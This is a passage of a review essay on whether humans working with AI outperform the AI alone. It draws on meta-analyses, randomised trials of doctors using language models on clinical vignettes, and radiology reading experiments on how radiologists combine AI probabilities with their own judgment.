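That separation also matters because the human is sometimes the better partner. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared every team with its AI, the average difference was +0.30 standard deviations in the team's favor, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. The 2024 data show AI alone outperforming human-AI teams by about half a standard deviation where it is also better than the person, but they don't show that it does so generally. Where people were stronger, the team beat the AI by 2.20 standard deviations, which raises the overall average. *AutoAnalysis* lists the comparison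 with the AI alone as a secondary outcome but gives no figure for it in the text.

### How far the averages apply

The results vary widely. I², the share of variation between effect sizes that is not due to sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 data and 93.8% in *AutoAnalysis*. The 2024 estimates imply that true effects are spread around −0.23 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so roughly a third would lie outside the range from −1.3 to +0.9. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, teams did worse than the better partner in 175 comparisons and better in 140.

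The average is stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single experiment or paper is left out. But it is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or office, where it helps much more to know whether the AI outperforms the people there.

Experiments with an AI-alone arm, which make up 54 of the 451 in *AutoAnalysis*, may also be unusual. An AI is easiest to score by itself when a task has clear answers and the AI can complete it without help, and it is also most likely to win under those conditions. A reviewer of the 2024 paper similarly said that researchers tend to study tasks on which AI performs well. The 2024 analysis also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, because there is no separate score to compare with.

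Roughly half of the 2024 effect sizes came from crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online. They have less at stake than a doctor or a judge and may know little about the subject. Their teams scored 0.29 below the better partner, compared with 0.14 for other participants, though that difference could be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other people. An average based partly on crowdworkers may therefore understate how much AI helps professionals. But experts and non-experts had the same average loss in the 2024 data, 0.23, so there is no sign that expertise removes the loss against a stronger AI.

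The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that few included feedback to participants on whether their answers were right.

Publication bias probably affects the two comparisons differently. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. The gains of 0.64 and 0.53 may therefore be too high. Neither meta-analysis found a significant pattern of this kind when comparing teams with the better partner.

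Another problem is that most of the 2024 experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Teams lost 0.59 with simple statistical models but only 0.02 with deep neural networks. *AutoAnalysis* covers newer systems, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and a model can be out of date by the time a journal publishes an experiment with it. The agents that ran the review were much newer than GPT-4, the model used in the 2024 diagnostic trial mentioned at the start.

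### Why −0.23 and −0.35 are not a trend

The two figures alone don't show that adding people does more harm as AI improves. The difference between them is 0.12, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published intervals, of about −0.11 to 0.35, which includes zero. Removing outliers from both analyses also reverses their order, leaving a loss of 0.25 in the 2024 data and 0.20 in *AutoAnalysis*.

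The two analyses also cover different kinds of AI and different experiments, and a change in the mix can move the average by itself. In the 2024 analysis, the AI was stronger in 67% of comparisons. Weighting the effects for stronger AI (−0.54) and stronger humans (+0.46) by their shares gives −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If the AI had been stronger in 81% of comparisons and people had used it just as well, the same calculation would give −0.35, and the drop would reflect a change in what AI can do.

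Within the 2024 data, by contrast, later experiments had better results for teams. The average effect relative to the better partner was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that there was no overall effect for 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see possible signs of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun to design experiments with synergy in mind. But teams in the 2022 experiments also beat the AI alone by 0.82, after trailing it slightly in the two previous years, so the later experiments may have included more tasks at which people were better than the AI. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with similar people and successive models.

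### Clinicians with language models

Pooled studies of clinicians have mostly examined whether AI helps them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, found that 121 favoured human-AI teams over human-only practice. According to the review, this count should not be treated as an estimate of how well such teams work, because the outcomes ranged from task performance to whether users liked the system, and few studies tracked effects on patients.

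A narrower analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), pooled 15 studies in which 498 physicians made diagnoses, covering 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with a language model were more accurate than those without one, by g = 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). This would put the average assisted physician at about the 58th percentile of unassisted ones. This effect is less than half the average gain in *AutoAnalysis*, but the tasks and measures differ too much to say why.

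The pooled comparison is with unassisted physicians, not with the language model alone, so it measures augmentation and leaves synergy open.

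## Randomised trials of doctors using language models

A few randomised trials have compared the scores of doctors using a language model, doctors without it, and the model alone. The doctors work on written patient cases, called vignettes. The trials assign doctors at random to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

### The 2024 trial of diagnosis

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, which took place at the end of 2023 with 50 American doctors, 26 of them fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training. All of them could use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes.

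The vignettes described real patients and gave the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. The vignettes had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers chose the six from a set of 105, avoiding cases that were too simple or extremely rare. They also replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

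For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know where an answer came from awarded up to 19 points:

- 3 points for plausible diagnoses, one for each
- 6 points for findings that support them, two for each diagnosis
- 6 points for findings that count against them, two for each diagnosis
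- 2 points for the final diagnosis
- 2 points for the next steps

The final diagnosis therefore makes up only about a tenth of the score, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the diagnoses were right. A doctor who gets everything else right but leaves out the findings against each diagnosis scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. This gives thorough writers an advantage over terse ones.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. Adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

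GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers refined its prompt over several rounds and ran it three times on each of the six vignettes. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had used a language model less than once a month or never, so they may often have seen worse answers than the researchers did. Part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it could therefore come from poor prompting rather than from doctors rejecting or overlooking good advice.

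The size of the gap is also uncertain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group, who didn't have access to it, with an interval from 2 to 30. The relevant comparison for synergy is with the doctors who used GPT-4, whom it outscored by about 14 points. If that estimate is equally uncertain, its interval runs from about 0 to 28. Goh and colleagues call GPT-4's lead over both groups significant, but by this rough calculation the evidence that doctors lowered its score is borderline.

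### Treatment decisions and published puzzles

Unlike a diagnosis, which is usually right or wrong, a treatment decision often has several defensible answers. For a patient with a large lung nodule, an immediate biopsy makes sense if the patient is unlikely to come back, but a scan may suit someone who dreads the procedure. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested such decisions with 92 doctors and five vignettes, releasing the facts of each case in stages.

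Doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, based on five runs of each case. After adjustment, it scored 0.9 points higher than the doctors who used it (interval −7.2 to 9.0). GPT-4 clearly helped the doctors, but the second interval is too wide to tell whether the doctors lowered GPT-4's score by several points, raised it by several, or made no difference.

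The rubric gave credit for correct points and deducted nothing for wrong ones. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters, and adjusting for length cut the doctors' gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. Language models produce long answers easily, so a rubric like this one may also inflate the scores of AI working alone. A separate analysis of potential harm found no sign that GPT-4 made the doctors' plans safer or more dangerous. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% written without it.

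*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult cases, rather than five or six vignettes, all of which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Twenty specialists in internal medicine first listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each case without help. They then revised their lists, using either internet search and other standard sources or AMIE, a medical language model that Google built on its PaLM 2 model.

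The correct diagnosis appeared on 34% of the doctors' unaided lists, 44% of those revised with search, 52% of those revised with AMIE, and 59% of AMIE's own lists. AMIE always gave ten diagnoses and the doctors usually gave fewer, but its accuracy was still 59% when the researchers counted only as many of its diagnoses as the doctors had listed for the same case. Specialists also rated how appropriate each list was from 1 to 5. AMIE alone averaged 4.34 and doctors using it averaged 4.06, a statistically significant difference.

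The doctors in this study could see the images and tables in each case report, while AMIE received only the main text. In principle, they could have used this extra information to catch some of AMIE's errors.

AMIE may have had an advantage because published cases can end up in a model's training data. McDuff and colleagues separately analysed 56 cases that showed no overlap with the training data. On those cases, AMIE's lead over the doctors using it shrank from 7 points to 3 when a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counted, but grew from 4 points to 11 when only the first diagnosis counted. Such swings are unsurprising with so few cases, and they don't suggest that AMIE led only because it had memorised the answers.

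### A system designed for collaboration

The 2024 result prompted several of the same researchers to ask whether doctors would do better with a system designed to work with them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the 2024 vignettes and rubric with 70 new doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

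In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and scored 85%. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could change their answers. They scored 82%. Their initial answers, which served as the control, scored 75%. Both gains over the control were statistically significant.

To score the AI alone, the researchers graded 30 of the analyses it had given doctors in the first group. They report its score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results section. Its lead over the two groups of doctors was therefore between 2 and 8 points, and was not statistically significant. However, the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points between the two workflows, so it could easily have missed a real gap of this size. The AI's score may also be slightly too low, because it proposed seven next steps without ranking them and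 the graders counted only the first three.

This AI-alone score is easier to interpret than the one from 2024 because the graders marked the kind of answer that doctors saw. Doctors without AI had nearly identical scores in the two trials, and the AI alone had similar scores, but doctors with AI did much better in the newer trial. Everett and colleagues credit the tailored system. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT. Their participants were also more experienced with AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial.

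In the workflow where doctors answered first, the researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctors' initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't. This flaw bears on the theory of complementary errors, because an AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less able to correct the doctor's mistakes.

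### Trials with newer models

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and complex cases of kidney disease. Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, could each complete up to ten vignettes. The 53 participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw suggestions GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answers.

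The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of the control group's answers and 57.5% of the AI group's final answers. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The 19.6-point gap between GPT-5 and the doctors using it is the widest in any of these trials, and poor prompting can't explain it, because the participants didn't write the prompts. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of those answers and left 93 wrong. Only one answer went from right to wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

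Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group gave the right answer only 25.4% of the time, 12 points below the control group. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The AI group improved by 32 points after seeing the suggestions, but the randomised comparison with the control group shows a gain of only 20. Everett and colleagues used first answers like these as their control condition, which could have exaggerated the benefit of AI in their trial. But their control score of 75% was close to the 74% of the separate control group in 2024, so any exaggeration was probably small.

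The newest trial with AI-alone scores is part of *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026). The paper's 100 cases come from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. In the trial, 101 generalist doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

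Each plan received an F1 score, which combines the share of its recommendations that were appropriate with the share of the necessary steps it included. More dangerous errors lowered the score more. Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, and the difference was larger among those who used it. But they still scored lower than the leading language models did alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

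Wu and colleagues also calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers to the doctors. The doctors had evidently thought of useful steps that those answers lacked. Synergy should be easier to achieve on a treatment plan than on a yes-or-no question, because a plan can include suggestions from both the doctor and the model, but the doctors in the trial didn't achieve it.

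The scoring may have put doctors at a disadvantage. Eight language models drew up the list of possible actions, which specialists then rated, so a sensible step that none of the models had proposed might have earned no credit. A language model also did the grading, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often treated implied steps as missing. This may have lowered doctors' scores, because doctors leave a lot implied when they write to colleagues. However, the automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

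### Help for doctors, and the cost to the AI's score

The table leaves out the trial by Wu and colleagues, which used a different kind of score. "Without AI" means that doctors had conventional sources such as internet search, except in the nephrology trial.

| Trial | Doctors | Model | Measure | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | GPT-4 | Median rubric score | 74 | 76 | 92 |
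| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 92 | GPT-4 | Mean rubric score | 36 | 43 | 44 |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 | AMIE | Correct diagnosis in a list of up to ten | 44 | 52 | 59 |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | GPT-4 with custom instructions | Mean rubric score | 75 | 85 (AI first), 82 (doctor first) | 87 or 90 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | GPT-5 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 37 | 58 | 77 |

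AI clearly helped doctors in every trial except the one from 2024. Several trials that compared only doctors with and without AI point the same way:

- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, report that doctors diagnosed 49.4% of rare-disease cases correctly with the language model RaDaR and internet search, against 28.0% with search alone.
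- In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had a language model.
- Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country where doctors first took a course in using AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it.

These comparisons don't measure synergy. RaDaR alone found the correct diagnosis for 48% to 84% of patients at four hospitals, but those cases differed from the ones in the trial, so the figures can't be compared with the doctors' 49.4%. The gains were also measured on written cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with real patients in Kenya, help from a language model did not significantly change how often treatment failed.

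The evidence that doctors lower the AI's score is weaker than the evidence that AI helps doctors, but the AI alone had the highest score in all five trials in the table. The strongest evidence comes from the nephrology trial, where the gap was 20 points and participants left 93 answers wrong after seeing the right one. McDuff and colleagues also provide good evidence, because they used hundreds of cases and directly compared AMIE's lists with those of doctors using it. There was almost no sign of a loss in the trial of treatment decisions, and the loss that Everett and colleagues found could be due to chance.

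Most of these trials were too small to reliably detect a modest lead for the AI alone over doctors using it. Their designers chose sample sizes for comparing groups of doctors, and added the AI alone as a secondary comparison. In the trial of treatment decisions, the interval for the AI's lead over assisted doctors was about 16 points wide. With that much uncertainty, a true lead of five points would be statistically significant less than a quarter of the time.

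With six vignettes, a single one on which GPT-4 scored 32% instead of 92% would lower its average by 10 points, so the average is an imprecise guide to how it would do on other patients. Using more vignettes would solve this problem. Recruiting more doctors wouldn't, and running the AI more often on the same vignettes helps only a little, because it shows only how much the AI's answers vary from one run to the next.

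A trial's result depends on which cases it uses as well as how many. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with PULSE, an AI system that searches the medical literature, and found that doctors became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while PULSE did not. A trial of unusual cases may therefore give the AI a bigger lead than it would have in an ordinary clinic. This applies particularly to the published puzzles that McDuff and colleagues used.

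### The human work inside a vignette

The main objection to these trials is that the AI never works entirely alone. Before a vignette can mention a purple, lacy rash, someone has to examine the patient, notice the rash and decide to record it. Someone also has to ask the right questions, order the right tests and leave out irrelevant details. The AI relies on a tidy summary of this work, just as the formula in the 1972 Hodgkin's study relied on the pathologists' ratings.

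The researchers largely accept this. McDuff and colleagues write that nobody would have such a complete and coherent case report when a patient first arrives. Everett and colleagues say that their trial took information gathering for granted and did not test it. They add that language models may have a further advantage because they learn from many texts written like vignettes.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude from a score of 92% that GPT-4 could replace a doctor. The model might do far worse with a patient who describes symptoms vaguely and forgets to mention a drug. But the objection doesn't explain why doctors using an AI scored lower than the AI alone, because both started from the same written case and benefited from any clinician's work it contained.

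However, vignettes remove one of the main ways a doctor could improve on an AI. At the bedside, the doctor may notice that a patient is frightened, confused or sicker than the test results suggest. In a vignette, this information is either available to both the doctor and the AI or left out. The trials may therefore underestimate what doctors could add in a real clinic, even if they correctly measure what doctors add to a written case.

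One reply to the objection is that AI can now gather some of the information itself. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* tested a version of AMIE that interviewed simulated patients, and compared it with primary care doctors across 159 scenarios. Specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate, whether they counted only its first choice or a longer list. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a system that works through a diagnosis step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases.

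These results weaken the claim that AI does well only when a clinician has prepared the case. Someone still has to write a simulated patient's story and decide which facts the patient can reveal, and a simulated patient can't be physically examined. These comparisons are also between the AI and doctors working without it, so they can't show whether a doctor and an AI taking the history together would do better than the AI alone.

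For some medical work, a written case is a realistic test. The specialists who answered the original questions behind the cases in *First, do NOHARM* worked from the referring doctor's question and the medical record, without seeing the patients. An AI doing this job depends on the referring doctor's work just as the specialist does, so the comparison is fair. However, the researchers edited the cases and added missing details, which makes them somewhat tidier than the originals.

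There is also some evidence that realism reduces the AI's advantage. A 2026 review of clinical studies, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, found that language models beat the people they were compared with in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. To find out how much of the AI's lead depends on the vignettes, researchers would need to have doctors, an AI, and doctors with the AI each start from the patient, and score all three on the same outcome.

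## Reading experiments with radiologists

The objection to vignettes applies only partly to radiology. In a reading study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions. This is closer to a radiologist's real job than a written case is, because radiologists normally work from images on a screen, often far from the patient. The AI can also work from the image itself, without anyone having to describe it. Radiologists can state how likely they think a finding is, with and without the AI's estimate, so researchers can measure how they combine that estimate with their own judgment.

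### 227 radiologists and one classifier

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam.

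The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding, without an explanation or a mark on the image. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experiment independently varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which made four conditions. The AI never had the history, which can change the likely diagnosis. A cloudy patch in the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

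Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The repeated readings show how the AI changed a particular radiologist's opinion of a particular patient.

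Many chest findings have no definitive test. For example, only surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart without imaging. So five experienced chest specialists at another hospital set the reference standard. Each assessed every patient, with the history available, and estimated the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

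### A better reader that didn't help on average

Imaging studies often summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's did not.

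Agarwal and colleagues measured radiologists' error as the distance between their stated probability of a finding and the right answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. The error averaged 0.226 when radiologists had only the X-ray. Clinical history lowered it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a 95% interval of about −0.005 to 0.011, which rules out an improvement of more than about 2%.

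Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. They also spent 4% longer on each patient. The chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Low effort or poor skill is therefore an unlikely explanation.

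Some of these results depend on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the five experts, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists, or 48% if the participants setting the standard had read without the history. With this last standard, the benefit of clinical history also disappeared. This isn't surprising, because radiologists who see the same history as the people setting the standard will tend to agree with them more. But no standard they tried showed a large average benefit from the AI, with the estimated change in error ranging from a fall of 0.006 to a rise of 0.019. The lack of a large benefit is therefore a firmer result than the AI's rank among radiologists or the value of the history.

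The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists made smaller errors with its prediction than without it, though the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better than both the AI alone and radiologists who saw its prediction.

### What a correct update would be

A model of how radiologists revise their beliefs explains both effects. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With O for the radiologist's odds, the model is

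log O(with AI) = b × log L + d × log O(alone).

L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the finding than for a patient without it. The weight b shows how much the radiologist relies on the AI's evidence, and d shows how much they rely on their own. A radiologist who reasons correctly has b = d = 1 and works out L by comparing only patients who look the same to them. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. Correlation neglect, the double counting described earlier, means working out L across all patients.

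Suppose that 15% of patients have an airspace opacity, roughly the rate in the experiment. A radiologist puts one patient at 40%, which is odds of 0.67, and the AI gives 30%. Imagine 100 patients whom this radiologist would put at 40%. Of these, 40 have an opacity and 60 don't, and the AI gives 30% to 8 of the 40 and 24 of the 60. The AI's 30% is therefore half as likely for a patient with an opacity (20%) as for one without (40%), so L is 0.5. The odds fall to 0.33 and the probability to 25%, which matches a direct count, since 8 of the 32 patients the AI puts at 30% have an opacity.

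Across all patients, however, 30% is twice the usual rate of 15%. If the AI is calibrated, L is then (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about 2.4, and the same prediction seems to be evidence for an opacity. This is because 30% is high for an average patient, even though it is low for one whose X-ray already looks suspicious. The table shows the radiologist's final estimate under different habits, using the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for b and keeping d at 1 for simplicity.

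| How the radiologist uses the AI's 30% | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 40% |
| Updates correctly | 0.5 | 25% |
| Gives it too little weight | 0.84 | 36% |
| Counts the X-ray twice, with full weight | 2.43 | 62% |
| Counts the X-ray twice, with too little weight | 1.26 | 46% |

Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still an improvement. Correlation neglect can make radiologists adjust in the wrong direction. In this example, the radiologist should have gone down from 40% but went up instead. The same thing happened in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, although they should have given lower ones.

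A confident AI rarely causes this problem, because its evidence points the same way however the radiologist calculates L. Suppose the radiologist estimates a 20% chance that a patient has the finding, and the AI estimates 2%. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist's estimate falls only to about 12%. If about 2% of such patients have the finding, the radiologist is more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone.

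### How strong the evidence for the two errors is

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used 11,420 cases in which the same radiologist had judged the same finding in the same patient with and without the AI. They worked out what a correct update would have been by training a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then checked which version of L best fitted the probabilities that radiologists actually gave. The version with correlation neglect fitted far better than those without it, and its estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for the radiologist's own.

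The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for poor calibration, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.62, but correlation neglect still gave the best fit. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the data couldn't distinguish between the versions. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this modelling.

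If both errors are real, correcting only one could make radiologists less accurate. In the table, a radiologist who counts the X-ray twice ends up at 46% when giving the AI little weight and at 62% when giving it full weight, much further from the correct 25%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help when the AI is confident but could do harm when it isn't.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*), Moehring suggests two remedies that the experiment did not test. One is to train people to combine probabilities. The other is to build AI that concentrates on what people overlook, so that there is less overlap to account for.

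### Which cases should go to whom

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI, given the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and varied the cost of missing a finding. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss.

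For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should take on more cases, but never more than about half, and they should read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The allocation that minimizes losses from errors would also save about $5 per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

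If radiologists combine the evidence correctly and a miss costs more than $100, many more cases should go to radiologists who see the AI's prediction. Even at $10,000 per miss, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because paying a radiologist $10 to read each one would not change the decision.

These figures come from radiologists who read a mix of easy and hard cases. If the AI handled the easy ones, radiologists would learn that the cases they received were hard, and might read them differently. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist looking for an opacity may notice something else. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, propose a more general method that learns from past cases when to ask a person and what to show them. It adjusts without retraining when the value placed on the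 person's time changes. In tests that included real interactions between radiologists and an AI, it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tried.

### Which radiologists gain

An average effect near zero could also mean that the AI helps some radiologists and harms others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 of the participants on 15 findings. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools didn't predict who would benefit.

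Skill did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, and found no statistically significant link between the two. When they used the same cases for both, the link was significant, and each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of benefit. Using the same cases can make weaker radiologists seem to gain more because someone who reads a set of cases unusually badly by chance will probably do better on them the next time, with or without an AI.

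Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The same problem may affect this result. It is less likely to affect their results for confident and uncertain AI predictions, because the AI's prediction doesn't vary by chance from one reading to the next.

Yu and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy on the individual case mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the experts' average, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points. In the few cases where it was off by more than 80, their errors rose by 17 points. Radiologists therefore often failed to recognise a bad prediction, even though they gave the AI too little weight overall.

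*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyzes all 227 radiologists and partly revises the finding about skill. It measures how accurate each radiologist was without the AI, and how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy, which is called calibration. Accuracy one standard deviation lower went with about 0.7 percentage points more gain from the AI among equally calibrated radiologists, and calibration one standard deviation better went with about 0.5 points more among equally accurate ones. The calibration result makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to follow the AI. But it was not significant under another common measure of calibration, or in a sample of 140 radiologists like the one Yu and colleagues used.

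Martin also reports that average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI, but this gain is a poor measure of the AI's value. Across 13 of the 15 findings, the experts judged a finding to be present only 4.3% of the time, so a reader who always answered "absent" would have been about 96% accurate on them. The half-point gain could come entirely from fewer false alarms.

### Mammography and other imaging

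All these results come from one experiment with an old classifier that showed radiologists only a number. Reading studies in mammography have used commercial systems, some of which mark suspicious areas. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean study that compared five breast specialists and five general radiologists on 200 cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a more recent study from Singapore, tested an AI with doctors still in specialist training. The table gives AUCs.

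| Readers | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, breast specialists | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Korea, general radiologists | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Singapore, senior residents | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Singapore, junior residents | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In every row, the AI alone did best. The Korean radiologists improved greatly with its help, and the gap between assisted specialists and the AI could be due to chance. The residents in Singapore improved so little that chance could explain the gains. Fully qualified consultants there scored 0.90 without help, which was not significantly different from the AI's score.

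Not every study finds that radiologists working with AI do worse than the AI alone. According to *Clinical value of AI in mammogram assessment*, a trade report, radiologists in one experiment looked again at the mammograms an AI had flagged. Their AUC was then 0.948, not significantly different from the AI's.

A single AUC can also hide a change in the kind of error. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have a bowel blockage. The AI alone had 82% sensitivity and 82% specificity. With its help, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77% to 93%, but their sensitivity stayed below 50%. They used the AI to rule the condition out but still missed more than half of the sick children, most of whom the AI would have caught. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 63% for the radiologists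 alone, 70% for them with the AI, and 82% for the AI alone.

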